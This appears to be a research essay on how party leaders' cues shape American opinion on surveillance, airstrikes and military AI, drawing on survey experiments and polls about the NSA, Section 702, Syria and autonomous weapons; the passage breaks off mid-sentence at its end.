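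People can be open to an argument and still follow their leader. In the invented example, people who read both texts took the argument seriously but still ended up closer to Trump than they began. In the actual experiment, leaders' positions often moved people more than the arguments did, so an argument can reduce a leader's influence without cancelling it. *Research finds Americans are more receptive to counter-partisan messages than previously thought* (2023), a release from MIT's Sloan School of Management, adds that the leaders' positions came without the supporting talking points that partisan media usually supply. Including them could have increased the leaders' advantage.

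The effect of party cues depends a great deal on the issue. Tappin (2023), in *Estimating the Between-Issue Variation in Party Elite Cue Effects*, combined earlier data with a new experiment on 34 issues to estimate how much cue effects vary from issue to issue. This variation was probably between a third and two-thirds as large as the variation between published studies. If one experiment finds a 3-point effect and another a 15-point effect, much of the difference may therefore come from the issues they tested. *Information and Issue Constraints on Party Cues* notes earlier evidence that cues barely affect opinions on abortion, which most people settled long ago. A president's effect on opinion about the minimum wage may not carry over to AI weapons.

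People's response to a cue also depends on how they encounter it. Most experiments state a leader's position in a single line, whereas news reports also give details of the policy. Skytte (2025), in *The Effect of Real-news Party Cues*, used cues as they appear in real coverage and found that most people barely changed their policy views. This is consistent with Tappin and McKay's finding that policy information weakens cues. But some of Skytte's participants may have already known the parties' positions, in which case the small effects would partly reflect earlier persuasion.

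### Convictions about war and allies

In July 2014, Democratic and Republican voters disagreed about Israel's military action in Gaza, even though their leaders' shared support for Israel should have brought them together. After rocket fire from Gaza, Israel launched airstrikes and then a ground incursion. The US Senate unanimously blamed Hamas, and prominent members of both parties defended Israel. But in a Gallup poll that month, 65% of Republicans and only 31% of Democrats called Israel's actions justified. In a Pew poll a few days later, 60% of Republicans blamed Hamas, while Democrats split almost evenly between blaming Hamas and blaming Israel.

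Kertzer and Zeitzoff (2017), in *A Bottom-Up Theory of Public Opinion about Foreign Policy*, use these polls to argue that voters have principles even if they lack information about the world. In their account, people start from their core beliefs and then look for guidance from anyone they trust, including other ordinary people. In five survey experiments between 2014 and 2016, they found that cues from social peers were at least as strong as cues from political elites. Published polls may therefore become cues themselves. A Republican who reads that most Republicans oppose a weapon has some reason to resist a president who supports it.

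Those who stress the influence of leaders reply to the Gaza example that voters can hear more than one message even when politicians agree. Guisinger and Saunders point out that older opinions can keep circulating after leaders reach a consensus, and that people who hear little about an issue may carry over party divisions from related issues. Democrats in 2014 might have applied what they had learned from earlier disputes over the Middle East.

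Experimental evidence also indicates that leaders influence support for a war more than facts about it do. John Mueller, who studied support for the wars in Korea and Vietnam, argued in 1973 that public support for a war falls in proportion to the logarithm of casualties. A rise from 100 deaths to 1,000 should then reduce support as much as a rise from 1,000 to 10,000. Adam Berinsky, one of the researchers behind the waterboarding experiment, tested a hypothetical intervention in South Korea in June 2006. Partisan cues changed support for it, though Democrats did not become more supportive when their own party backed it. Information about casualties made no significant difference. The Iraq war was then at a low point and the parties were already far apart in every experimental group, so the result may not apply to less divided issues.

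The experiments leave open whether the peer effect helps people resist their leaders outside a survey. In a survey, researchers can vary peer opinion without changing what leaders say. In everyday life, peers may have taken their view from a leader, and could then reinforce that leader's position as easily as help people resist it.

The United States has had an alliance treaty with South Korea since the 1950s. *Alliance Commitment in an Era of Partisan Polarization* tested how firmly Americans support it, using a scale from −5 (strongly disagree) to +5 (strongly agree). In a March 2023 survey of 625 people that mentioned no leaders, average support for defending South Korea was positive in all four conflict scenarios, even when the scenario included thousands of American casualties. Republicans were about a point less supportive than Democrats. Reminding people of the treaty, the cost or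 the shared threat had little effect.

In an earlier survey of 1,896 people, *Alliance Commitment in an Era of Partisan Polarization* found that leaders did have an effect. Respondents saw a made-up news story in which Biden, Trump or an invented expert promised to defend South Korea. Compared with the expert's version, Trump's name raised Republican support by more than 1 point, although the promise contradicted much of what he had said about allies, and lowered Democratic support by about 0.3 points. Biden's name raised Democratic support by about 0.4 points and did not change Republican support. Attributing the story to CNN, Fox News or the Associated Press made no significant difference.

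In another part of the survey, people read invented tweets about sending more troops to South Korea. A mild complaint that the country relied too much on American help cut Republican support for sending troops by about a point. Support fell by another half a point when the tweet said that South Korea was "ripping us off", a phrase associated with Trump. Democrats' support did not change significantly. Tweets that appealed to duty and American values had no significant effect on either party. The stronger phrase may have worked as an unnamed cue from Trump, as the researchers suspect, but the mild complaint had no such link to him. It came from an unknown user, so its effect fits Kertzer and Zeitzoff's claim that ordinary people can persuade as well as politicians.

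These averages may hide people who did not move at all. *Elite Cues and Public Attitudes Towards Military Alliances* looked for such people by dividing each party's voters into four wings, according to whether they were isolationist and how willing they were to use force. It then tested cues about forming and keeping alliances in two conjoint experiments. Most wings followed cues from their own party's leaders, but staunch supporters of alliances among Democrats and consistent sceptics among Republicans discounted them. These voters differ from the rest in having a consistent outlook on alliances. Caring about an issue may do less to make people resist cues, since even the Republicans who cared most followed Trump's liberal cues in *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cuetaking*.

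### Forming an opinion before the party speaks

Few voters have settled views on a new issue, but they might form their own if they learn about it early enough. Kashner and Stalinski (2024) tested this in *Preempting polarization* using net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic equally. Democratic politicians support it and Republican politicians oppose it, but most voters know little about it.

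The researchers recruited 851 Republicans online and gave them all the same two-part material, varying only the order of the parts. One part was a set of videos on the pros and cons of the policy that didn't mention parties. After watching, participants chose the side they found more convincing and explained why in at least 20 words. The other part described where the parties stood on the issue. At the end, each person divided a 50-cent bonus between themselves and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a charity that campaigns for net neutrality.

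People who formed a view before learning their party's position gave 21.6% of the bonus (about 11 cents), compared with 14.7% (about 7 cents) among those who learned the party's position first. In a follow-up survey that concealed its purpose, which the median participant took after 30 days, the people who had seen the videos first still supported net neutrality more. The groups did not differ in this way on two unrelated issues, blockchain voting and carbon capture, so the first survey had not just made people more agreeable.

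Republicans who did not yet know their party's position were also 16 points more likely to find an argument for net neutrality convincing. Kashner and Stalinski take this as proof that partisan signals can blind people to other arguments. The finding need not contradict Tappin, Berinsky and Rand, because someone who gives full weight to both the arguments and her party's view can still side with her party when she has to pick one. The donations are harder to explain that way, because by then both groups had seen everything. Little and Nunnari found no such order effect with ballot propositions. The written explanation may have made the difference, since people like to stay consistent with what they have put in their own words.

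The same procedure made no significant difference to donations among 841 Democrats, whose party favours net neutrality. Kashner and Stalinski suggest that Democrats may find it harder to go against their party, that support among them was already high, or that they saw less need to donate to a cause their party would defend anyway. The experiment is therefore evidence that early information can help Republicans resist an unwelcome party position, but it does not show whether it would do the same for Democrats if their own party took the unpopular side of an issue.

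People do not always keep their early opinions in real political disputes either. Satherley and colleagues (2018), cited by Kashner and Stalinski, surveyed New Zealand voters before and after a referendum on changing the flag became a party matter. Some voters turned against a position they had backed earlier. They already had an opinion but had probably never had to defend it.

### Conditions for resisting a cue

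A voter's opinion on a security question should be harder for a leader to change when more of these conditions hold:

1. She has her own grounds for the opinion, such as experience of a war that went badly or a moral objection to machines that kill. Agreement between the parties is not enough.
2. Her view belongs to a consistent outlook on the subject, as with committed supporters and opponents of alliances.
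3. She hears arguments against the leader's position, preferably from someone she does not associate with the other party. These usually reduce the leader's effect without cancelling it.
4. She knows what the policy would do in practice, not just who supports it.
5. She worked out and stated her view before she learned her party's position. The best evidence for this covers only Republicans and a single issue.
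6. She knows that people like her share the opinion, and they have not yet changed their minds.

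## What happened to views on surveillance and airstrikes when the presidency changed hands?

A change of president is a rougher version of a survey experiment, which changes the cue and holds everything else fixed. The new president takes over the same spy agencies and armed forces, and often keeps the same programmes running. If voters judge those programmes on their merits, each party's views should stay roughly the same, but if they judge them by who is president, Republicans and Democrats should switch positions.

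### Spying under Bush and Obama

Pew Research Center's *Public Says Investigate Terrorism, Even If It Intrudes on Privacy* (2013) compares two polls that asked Americans whether a newly revealed National Security Agency (NSA) programme was an acceptable way to investigate terrorism. ABC News and the Washington Post ran the first poll in January 2006, under George W. Bush. It asked about the NSA investigating terrorism suspects by listening to calls and reading emails between people in the United States and other countries without court approval. Pew Research Center and the Washington Post ran the second in June 2013, under Barack Obama. It asked about the NSA using secret court orders to track the phone records of millions of Americans.

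| Called it acceptable | January 2006 (Bush) | June 2013 (Obama) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 75% | 52% | −23 |
| Democrats | 37% | 64% | +27 |
| Independents | 44% | 53% | +9 |
| All adults | 51% | 56% | +5 |
| Partisan gap (Democrats minus Republicans) | −38 | +12 | +50 |

The national total barely moved. A second ABC News and Washington Post poll in late January 2006 had found 56%, exactly the 2013 figure. The totals hid a 50-point swing in the gap between the parties. The new gap also appeared in other polls. When Pew Research Center (2013) asked about the programme in different words a week after the 2013 poll, 58% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans approved. In July, Pew found 57% and 44%.

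However, the two main questions described different programmes. The 2006 question was about the content of suspects' calls, without a judge's approval, while the 2013 question was about the call records of millions of people, with a court's permission. A Democrat who cares mostly about court approval would have found the second programme more acceptable under any president. A Republican who supports spying on suspects but not on everyone would have found it less acceptable.

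In both July 2002 and June 2013, Pew also asked whether the government should be able to monitor everyone's email and online activities if officials say this might prevent attacks. Both times, 45% said yes. Support fell from 53% to 45% among Republicans and rose from 41% to 53% among Democrats, so the gap between the parties swung by 20 points. That suggests wording accounts for a good part of the 50-point swing, though people may also feel less need to defend a hypothetical power than a programme their president is running. The party samples were small (165 Republicans in 2013, with a margin of error of 9 points), so the Republican drop could be chance. The Democratic rise is harder to dismiss, since fear of terrorism was presumably higher in 2002, less than a year after the September 11 attacks, and should have made Democrats more willing to accept monitoring then.

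### The fight over Section 702

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets intelligence agencies make American communications companies hand over the messages of foreigners abroad, along with anything Americans wrote to them. Congress has to renew the power every few years, so pollsters have asked about it under several presidents. In November 2017, under Donald Trump, Morning Consult found that 50% of voters wanted to renew it, 16% did not and 34% had no opinion. In October 2023, under Joe Biden, overall support was similar once pollsters had explained the programme, but Republicans were now less supportive than Democrats. Morning Consult's *What U.S. Voters Think of Renewing a Key Government Surveillance Tool* reports that only 11% had heard a lot about it. Republicans were most likely to say they valued the opinions of Trump and their party's members of Congress on the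 subject.

Who holds the presidency doesn't explain every change in opinion. In a 2023 poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 44% of Republicans said it was sometimes necessary to sacrifice rights to prevent terrorism, down from 69% in 2011, SecurityWeek reported. A Democrat was president in both years. Between the two polls, Republicans had learned that the secret court that oversees this kind of surveillance had approved warrants against Carter Page, a former Trump adviser. Regular users of conservative news were especially likely to have heard about such abuses, according to Morning Consult. A party can turn against a power because it was used against the party's own people, and that grievance can last beyond an election.

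Trump returned to office in 2025 and urged Congress to extend Section 702. In March 2026, Demand Progress (2026), which campaigns against the programme in its present form, polled 1,251 likely voters. Only 17% of Republicans and 9% of Democrats wanted renewal without reforms, and 46% of Democrats wanted no renewal at all. These figures are not comparable with the 2017 ones because voters could now choose reform as a middle option, but they suggest that Republican voters had not simply adopted the president's position.

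Democratic politicians changed sides more visibly. In 2024, with Biden in the White House, 147 House Democrats, 71% of the caucus, voted to renew FISA Section 702 (House Intelligence Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Himes One-Page Fact Sheet on FISA Section 702*, 2026). In June 2026, an extension failed in the Senate when seven Republicans joined Democrats in voting against it (CBS News, *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears*, 2026). Part of the objection was to who would run the programme, since uproar over Bill Pulte's appointment as acting director of national intelligence put a last-minute extension in doubt in the House (CBS News, *House to take up last-minute extension of key FISA spy power*, 2026).

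Section 702 lapsed on 12 June. Collection continues because a court had approved a year of it in March, and by mid-November Congress had not decided whether to restore the law through the annual defence bill, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). Some critics have changed their views less than their parties have. PBS's *Trump urges extending FISA program as some lawmakers push for privacy protections* quotes Andy Biggs, a Republican congressman, who went against the wishes of a president from his own party by calling for protections for Americans' privacy.

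### Striking Syria

In August 2013 the Syrian government killed more than 1,400 people near Damascus with chemical weapons. Obama proposed missile strikes and asked Congress to approve them, but never carried them out. After another chemical attack in April 2017, Trump ordered strikes within days. ABC News and the Washington Post polled the public on both occasions, including twice within two weeks in 2013.

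| Supported missile strikes | 28 Aug–1 Sept 2013 (Obama) | 4–8 Sept 2013 (Obama) | 7–9 April 2017 (Trump) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 43% | 22% | 86% |
| Democrats | 42% | 38% | 37% |
| All adults | 36% | 30% | 51% |
| Partisan gap (Democrats minus Republicans) | −1 | +16 | −49 |

*Polling Data on the U.S. Airstrikes in Syria* (McElvein, 2017) compares the last two columns, in which Republican support for strikes rose by 64 points, from 22% to 86%, while Democratic support stayed about the same. But the 22% already reflected partisanship. ABC News/Washington Post's *Six in 10 Oppose U.S.-Only Strike on Syria* (2013) had called the lack of partisanship striking. A week later, after Obama had made his case for strikes, Republican opposition had risen from 55% to 71% (ABC News, *Opposition to Striking Syria Advances With Nearly Two-Thirds Now Opposed*, 2013). Republican support rose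 by 43 points from the 43% in the first column, which was measured before the debate.

Republicans that week seem to have been responding to an out-party cue. Pew Research Center's *Opposition to Syrian Airstrikes Surges* (2013) found the same pattern, with Republican support falling from 35% to 21% and opposition rising from 40% to 70%. The share of Republicans with no opinion fell from 24% to 9%, so many were making up their minds for the first time. Support fell even though some prominent Republicans had endorsed the strikes. Guisinger and Saunders, who ran their Syria experiment in the same days, found that messages from experts had little effect. The president's own advocacy seems to have moved opinion more than expert messages did, but against the strikes he supported.

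Another reason not to attribute the whole 2017 figure to loyalty to Trump is that pollsters asked in 2013 about strikes that might happen and in 2017 about strikes that had happened, and people tend to back a military action once it is under way. Gallup's *U.S. Support for Syria Strikes Rates Low in Historical Context* (2017) notes that ten other American military actions since 1983 had majority support. The April 2017 poll also asked about additional strikes, which, like those in the 2013 questions, had not yet happened. WEIS Radio's *51 percent back US strike on Syria*, a copy of ABC's write-up, gives 65% support for these among Republicans and 19% among Democrats. Compared with 2013, Republican support still rose by 22 to 43 points, and Democratic support, which had seemed not to move, fell by about 20. Further strikes after a retaliation differ somewhat from a first strike, so the actual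 shifts probably lie between the two comparisons.

Between 2013 and 2017, support for airstrikes on Syria rose from 21% to 77% among Republicans and from 35% to 45% among Democrats, according to Pew Research Center's *Public Supports Syria Missile Strikes, but Few See a 'Clear Plan'* (2017). The question's wording barely changed between the two years. Republicans moved much further than Democrats on every comparison but one: between the first 2013 poll and the 2017 question about additional strikes, Republican support rose by 22 points and Democratic support fell by 23. Democrats moved slightly further on the NSA, so the Syria results don't show that Republicans follow their leaders more in general. Democrats can also take the more hawkish position. After Trump announced that he would withdraw American troops from Syria, Hillary Clinton's voters opposed the withdrawal by 59% to 26%, and Trump's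 voters backed it by 76% to 14%, as The Intercept's *As Democratic Elites Reunite With Neocons* (2019) reports. Without an earlier poll on the same question, these figures show only where the two groups stood, and some of Clinton's voters may already have held that view.

Views on who should decide on war, the question closest to a principle, shifted with the presidency. In October 2002, before the Bush administration invaded Iraq, 32% of Republicans and 71% of Democrats said the final authority belonged to Congress. In 2013, when Obama was considering missile strikes on Syria, 75% of Republicans and 47% of Democrats said so. A ground invasion is a far bigger step than missile strikes and ought to make people keener to involve Congress, yet Republican support for Congress's authority was 43 points higher for the strikes. The share of voters who thought the president should get Congress's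 consent before acting in Syria then fell from 78% in 2013 to 60% in 2018, under Trump. Fox News' *Majority approves of airstrikes to punish Syria* traces the drop mainly to Republicans.

### Soldiers against protesters

A president's power to use troops at home might seem the most likely to divide people by party, because the troops may face one party's supporters. In 2022 researchers presented two fictional emergencies to 800 registered voters and 137 mid-career officers at the US Naval War College. In one, supporters of a losing presidential candidate surrounded the Wisconsin State Capitol to stop officials certifying the result. In the other, a protest over a statue turned into a week of rioting. The researchers randomly described the protesters as Republicans or Democrats, then asked whether the president should send in soldiers from the Army's 101st Airborne Division.

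The researchers expected voters to be more willing to send troops against the other party, but found almost no sign of this. At the Capitol, 64% supported sending soldiers against the other party's protesters and 60% against their own. In the riot, 73% supported it in both cases. Most voters favoured using the army to restore order, whichever party was involved. With about 400 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a bias of a few points, but not one as large as the swings over Syria.

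Military officers were less willing than the public to send soldiers, whichever party was protesting. Across the two emergencies, 23% of officers supported it, compared with 67% of the public. Officers objected to soldiers doing police work, but 64% wanted to give the police military-style equipment, compared with 53% of the public. The objection was strongest among officers with more than twenty years' service, and veterans in the public sample did not share it. The researchers attribute this to long careers, in which officers absorb the norm and those who reject it tend to leave. Only about a fifth of the college's students answered the survey, and officers with firm views may have been more likely to respond.

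The experiment varied the target of the power but did not name the president who would use it. It therefore shows that people will apply a rule evenly to both sides when no leader has told them what to think, but not whether they would still do so after a president of their own party had called the protesters a threat and the opposition had called the deployment an abuse.

### Ruling out other explanations

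Threats as well as presidents change between polls, but a newly alarming threat should usually push both parties the same way. In a September 2023 experiment, 3,335 Democrats and Republicans either read nothing or read the same intelligence warnings about China, credited to Biden's administration, Trump's administration or non-partisan experts. The warnings raised support for tougher policies by similar amounts in both parties, whoever they were credited to. Changing threats could explain the 2013 and 2017 polls only if events in Syria had alarmed Republicans but not Democrats.

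A party can also appear to change its mind because people join or leave it. Pew's yearly averages of party identification can be used to check this for the NSA figures. In 2006, Republicans made up 27.8% of the public and 75% of them accepted the surveillance, or about 21% of all adults. In 2013, they made up 23.9% and 52% of them accepted it, or about 12% of all adults. If nobody had changed their mind, two in five of the Republicans who accepted surveillance would have had to leave the party or die within seven years, while the number of Republicans who did not accept it grew by two-thirds. Some of this surely happened, but not on that scale. Such a change in membership cannot have happened in one week of September 2013.

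A panel survey questions the same people more than once, so it could show how individuals' views changed. Suppose 75 of 100 Republicans accept a programme in one poll and 52 of 100 accept it in a later one. Perhaps 23 people turned against it, or 33 turned against it and 10 began to accept it, or some who accepted it now call themselves independents. Unlike separate samples, a panel could show which of these happened and whether someone's party changed before her opinion did. It still would not prove that the president caused the change, because leaks and attacks during the same period could also have affected people's opinions.

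### Which AI questions could flip

Some of these reversals may be sensible. Surveillance is dangerous mainly because of what the people running it might do with it, so a voter who trusts Obama and distrusts Bush has a reason to answer differently in 2013 than she did under Bush. Strictly speaking, she is not taking cues, because her opinion depends on who holds the power and need not depend on what any leader thinks. The distinction matters little to an AI company with a rule against mass surveillance, because in either case the rule gains supporters in one party and loses them in the other when the presidency changes hands.

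The objection to autonomous weapons is different. Someone who thinks a machine should not decide to kill, because it makes mistakes and nobody answers for them, has the same reasons under any president. Opinion on AI surveillance is therefore more likely to reverse, and if a Democrat succeeds Trump, the most likely change is that Democrats relax about it and Republicans begin to worry. A company can take only limited comfort from this. In the Syria polls, opinions about killing people with missiles swung at least as far as opinions about phone records had, once a particular president had ordered the strike. People might hold the principle in the abstract and still abandon it when asked whether the president was right to use a particular weapon last week.

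## What did people think of AI weapons and AI surveillance before leaders took sides?

Researchers had been asking Americans about machines that kill without a human decision for more than a decade before the Trump administration's 2026 dispute with Anthropic. Under Biden, the Pentagon promoted military AI while promising to follow the ethical principles it had first published in 2019. Defense One (2023) reported that lawmakers and industry figures such as Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google's parent company Alphabet, presented AI as a contest between democracies and autocracies. These messages were mostly one-sided and probably reached few voters, since few follow defence technology. The opinions people held then are the baseline for judging how much the dispute changed them.

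### The argument over "killer robots"

In 2013 Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, surveyed 1,000 Americans about fully autonomous weapons through YouGov. She reported in *How Do Americans Feel About Fully Autonomous Weapons* (Duck of Minerva, 2013) that 55% opposed them, including nearly 40% who were strongly opposed, while 26% were in favour and 18% were not sure. Opposition spanned the political spectrum and was strongest on the far left and the far right, so the issue did not seem to divide the parties. Opposition was also higher among well-educated and well-informed people. In Zaller's model such people split by party first, so the most opposed group in 2013 was also the one most exposed to later cues.

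Serving members of the armed forces were even more opposed, at 73%, though a sample of 1,000 can't have included more than a few of them.

Carpenter also asked people to explain their answers in their own words. She wrote for the politics site Good Authority that the most common themes among opponents included humanity, moral conscience and harm to civilians. One respondent said, "Killing should be subject to conscience which is an attribute machines lack." Supporters mostly wanted to keep American soldiers out of danger. Hardly anyone on either side suggested that machines might commit fewer war crimes than people, although some experts make that argument.

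These reasons mattered because of the Martens Clause in the Hague Conventions on the laws of war. Under the clause, states are to heed "the dictates of the public conscience" when no treaty covers a weapon. Human Rights Watch had cited it in calling for a ban, so the depth of public opposition had become part of a legal argument.

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, tested how firmly people opposed autonomous weapons in 2016. When he gave no scenario, 48% of respondents opposed the weapons, 38% supported them and 15% were unsure. Support rose when he described the weapons as protecting American troops or as more effective than the alternatives. He concluded that it was too early to say the weapons offended the public conscience.

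Carpenter replied in *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016) that Horowitz had given people reasons to support the weapons but none to oppose them. He had not asked anyone to imagine the weapons malfunctioning or killing civilians. She cited work by Sarah Kreps, who found that polls on drone strikes had inflated support by assuming that the strikes were legal and effective. She also noted that half of Horowitz's respondents stayed opposed even after reading his favourable scenarios. Opposition had started at 48%, so if that figure is right, the scenarios mostly won over people who had been undecided.

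Horowitz answered that he had left out scenarios in which the weapons did worse because he expected such scenarios only to add to the opposition Carpenter had already shown. He also argued that a neutral question has its own bias, since someone who dislikes all weapons will say no to an autonomous one. Most people, he added, know so little about the subject that their answers may not reflect a settled view. He predicted that as the weapons became a political issue, "elite discourse will shape viewpoints more."

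Carpenter and Horowitz were partly measuring different things. Carpenter wanted to know what people think when nobody is trying to persuade them, which is a reasonable way to study conscience. Horowitz's method comes closer to measuring what they think when somebody is, which is what a company needs to know when deciding whether its refusal to build AI weapons will stay popular. But his scenarios included only one side's arguments. In a real dispute, the other side would talk about malfunctions and dead civilians.

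Overall opposition hardly changed in the meantime. Ipsos found 61% opposed across 26 countries in December 2018 (Human Rights Watch 2019) and 62% across 28 countries two years later (Human Rights Watch 2021). The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots commissioned both polls. TRENDS Research & Advisory reports that 55% of Americans were opposed in the later poll, the same share Carpenter found in 2013. But a steady total is weak evidence of firm opinions, because individual reversals like those Zaller and Feldman found can cancel out.

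### How much a lower error rate matters

A more demanding test is to offer people something they want in exchange for giving up human control. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka (2023) ran such a test with 999 American adults in June 2022 and reported it in *Algorithmic Aversion?*. Participants read about a United Nations operation against the militant group Boko Haram in Nigeria, whose commander wanted to strike a suspected training camp in a village. The commander could send a drone whose human pilot would choose the target, or one whose computer program would choose it without further human input. Participants then said which drone they preferred.

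The researchers varied what people read about the risk of mistaking civilians for insurgents. The control group read no figures. Other groups read that, according to data from past operations, the risk was the same for both drones, somewhat higher for the piloted one, or much higher for the piloted one.

Only 7% of the control group preferred the autonomous drone. The researchers reported the differences between groups as odds ratios. The odds of a choice are the share of people who make it divided by the share who do not:

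odds = p / (1 − p)

The odds in the control group were 0.07 / 0.93, or about 0.075. Multiplying these odds by each reported ratio and converting the results back gives an approximate percentage for each group.

| What people read about the risk to civilians | Change in the odds from the row above | Preferred the autonomous drone |
|---|---|---|
| No figures | | 7% |
| Same risk for both drones | × 2.0 | about 13% |
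| Somewhat higher for the piloted drone | × 10.2 | about 61% |
| Much higher for the piloted drone | × 1.2 (could be chance) | about 66% |

When the risks were equal, nearly nine in ten people wanted a human to choose the target. But about half of all participants gave up that preference for a modest reduction in the risk to civilians. Few more did so when the piloted drone was much more dangerous. Roughly a third of people stayed with the human pilot even then, either because they objected on principle or because they did not believe the figures.

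People's starting beliefs explain part of the initial aversion. The researchers gave the control group's scenario to another 300 Americans and asked them to guess the risk. Their average guess was about 55% for the autonomous drone and 37% for the piloted one. But even those who thought the risks were about equal tended to prefer the piloted one.

Concerns about accountability affected people's willingness to use the autonomous drone less than one might expect from the legal debate. In a further survey, most people thought it would be harder to hold someone accountable for deaths the drone caused, but they were no less likely to choose it than other participants. Telling participants that officers in the chain of command would answer for unlawful killings did not make them more willing to use it either.

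Public opinion therefore depends almost entirely on an error rate that voters cannot check. Rosendorf and colleagues told participants that the rate came from past data, and most seem to have believed it. In a real dispute, the figure would probably come from a defence secretary or a general, and the opposing party might challenge it. Republicans and Democrats could then disagree about whether the weapon works even if they share the same values.

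The scenario might have inflated support, since few people have much sympathy for Boko Haram. The researchers, joined by Anja Dahlmann, tested this in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China by varying whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* reports that the type of enemy made no significant difference and that people in all four countries responded similarly to information about risk. Overall support was higher in China.

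### Rivals, allies and blame

News about other countries can also raise support. An early Brookings survey asked adult internet users whether AI should be developed for warfare, and 30% said yes, 39% said no and 32% were unsure. When told that adversaries were already developing such weapons, 45% said yes, 25% said no and 30% were unsure. The gain came almost entirely from people who would otherwise have said no.

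DiGiuseppe, Paula and Rommel surveyed 2,500 Americans for *AI on the Battlefield?* (2025) and found that support for lethal autonomous weapons rose when people learned that rivals were developing them, and also when they learned that allies were. They take this as a sign that security concerns can override opposition to taboo weapons. That explains the effect of rivals better than the effect of allies, whose weapons pose little threat. People may instead have taken the allies' decision as a sign that respectable governments find these weapons acceptable, which would mean they were partly responding to a cue.

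The same information did not reduce support for international cooperation to limit AI on the battlefield. Voters can want their country to have AI weapons if others do and still prefer that no country had them. A president can appeal to one preference and his opponents to the other without having to change anyone's values.

*The political viability of AI on the battlefield* (Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer, 2025) reports three experiments on trust and blame with a representative sample of Americans. Varying how much of the decision a machine made had little effect on how reliable people thought the system was. This is surprising, because Rosendorf's participants thought the autonomous drone was much riskier. The results may differ because Rosendorf's participants compared two drones side by side, which draws attention to the difference between them.

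Zwald and colleagues also found that people trusted the military operator less as the machine took over, and blamed the operator less when a mistake killed civilians. Voters who do not blame the operator may blame someone higher up, and what leaders say after the first accident could strongly affect which official, party or company they choose.

### Moral objections and practical ones

The third of participants who stuck with the human pilot might not all hold that view through a political campaign. Horowitz and Maxey (2026), in *Morally opposed?*, argue that this depends on whether a person holds the view as a moral conviction, a matter of right and wrong and not just of preference, and on whether she objects to what the weapon is or to what it might do. An earlier version, *Morally Opposed?* (2020), named four types of reaction, which fit these two dimensions roughly as follows. The example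 objections are invented.

| | Objects to what the weapon is | Objects to what it might do |
|---|---|---|
| Moral conviction | Moral instinct: "A machine should never decide to kill." | Moral outcome: "It will kill innocent people." |
| No moral conviction | Technology sceptic: "I don't trust computers with this." | Operational outcome: "It won't work as well as soldiers do." |

Someone in the right-hand column has in effect said what would change her mind. If a leader she trusts tells her that the weapon spares civilians or wins battles, she can support it without giving up anything she believes. Someone with a moral instinct against the weapon should be harder to persuade, because her objection doesn't depend on how well it performs.

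A leader can still get around her objection by telling her that it does not apply. If an official says that a human supervises the system, she can accept the weapon and keep her principle. People can easily disagree about what counts as supervision, as the case of the soldier who approves a computer's list shows.

Using two waves of the Cooperative Congressional Election Study, Horowitz and Maxey found that moral conviction was common, that opponents had different reasons, and that some people's views depended on outcomes, above all the protection of civilians. An Ipsos poll from December 2020 gives a rough idea of how common moral objections were. It found that 62% of respondents opposed autonomous weapons. Rosendorf and colleagues report that 66% of those opponents, or about 41% of all respondents, thought that letting machines decide to kill would cross a moral line. But 53% of opponents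 also said the weapons would be unaccountable, so many had more than one reason, and respondents were not asked which they held most firmly.

Carpenter cites torture as evidence that moral objections can hold. Scenarios favourable to torture swayed some Americans when researchers presented them, but a majority stayed opposed throughout the Bush years. However, national opinion on phone surveillance also held steady while the two parties' supporters swapped positions, so a stable majority does not show that nobody followed the president.

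The drone experiment gives another reason for caution. A month later, the researchers measured how strongly participants felt about human dignity, asking for example whether only humans should be allowed to kill other humans. Those who felt strongly were less likely to have chosen the autonomous drone. But when the piloted drone was even modestly riskier for civilians, many of them had chosen the autonomous one anyway. They may also have had a moral conviction about protecting civilians and decided that it mattered more.

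### Six military uses of AI

Weapons that choose their own targets are only a small part of military AI, and companies like Anthropic must decide about all of it. Jungherr and colleagues give the broadest picture of opinion as the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic was beginning. They surveyed 1,000 people in each of nine countries from 28 January to 2 March 2026, so the last answers came during the first weeks of the public conflict. They did not analyse their results by party.

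Respondents rated six uses of AI from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). Three involve killing and three do not, and within each group the human's role shrinks from one use to the next. The table compares the average ratings in the United States with those in the country most sceptical of autonomous killing and in one much more accepting.

| Use of AI | Lethal? | United States | United Kingdom | Taiwan |
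|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysing satellite images to find enemy supply routes | No | 5.22 | 5.08 | 5.40 |
| Recommending safe evacuation routes during combat | No | 5.15 | 4.94 | 5.33 |
| Controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications | No | 4.99 | 4.71 | 5.36 |
| Identifying possible targets for future air strikes | Yes | 4.85 | 4.67 | 5.38 |
| Suggesting attack options during combat | Yes | 4.83 | 4.45 | 5.28 |
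| Detecting and destroying enemy units without human intervention | Yes | 4.31 | 3.89 | 5.06 |

The midpoint of the scale is 4, although the paper gives it as 3.5. Americans on average found every use more appropriate than not, including autonomous killing. Removing the human from the decision lowered the average rating by 0.16 points in the non-lethal group (from 5.15 to 4.99) and by 0.52 points in the lethal group (from 4.83 to 4.31), about three times as much. Autonomous killing was the least popular use in all nine countries, even though the question was about a defence system. Jungherr and colleagues expect that people would have opposed an attacking weapon more strongly.

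Americans disagreed widely about autonomous killing, so their average rating of 4.31 does not mean they shared a mildly favourable view. The standard deviation, which measures how widely answers are spread, was 1.97, close to the 2.0 that would result if each of the seven possible answers had been equally popular. Some Americans found this use entirely appropriate, others not at all, and many fell in between. Of the 1,000 Americans, 221 gave no rating for it.

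The same Americans strongly agreed with the principle that machines should never be allowed to make life-and-death decisions without human control, with an average of 6.05 out of 7. That is hard to reconcile with their average rating of 4.31 for a system that destroys enemy units "without human intervention". Some may think that whoever switches the system on controls it, or that defending against an attack is different. People also tend to express more agreement when a survey asks whether they agree with a statement. Because the principle was far more popular than its application to a particular system, leaders have room to argue about particular systems without attacking the principle.

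### What goes with support for military AI

Jungherr and colleagues then tested which attitudes went with support across all six uses. Ignoring the factors with little bearing on the argument, their estimate was:

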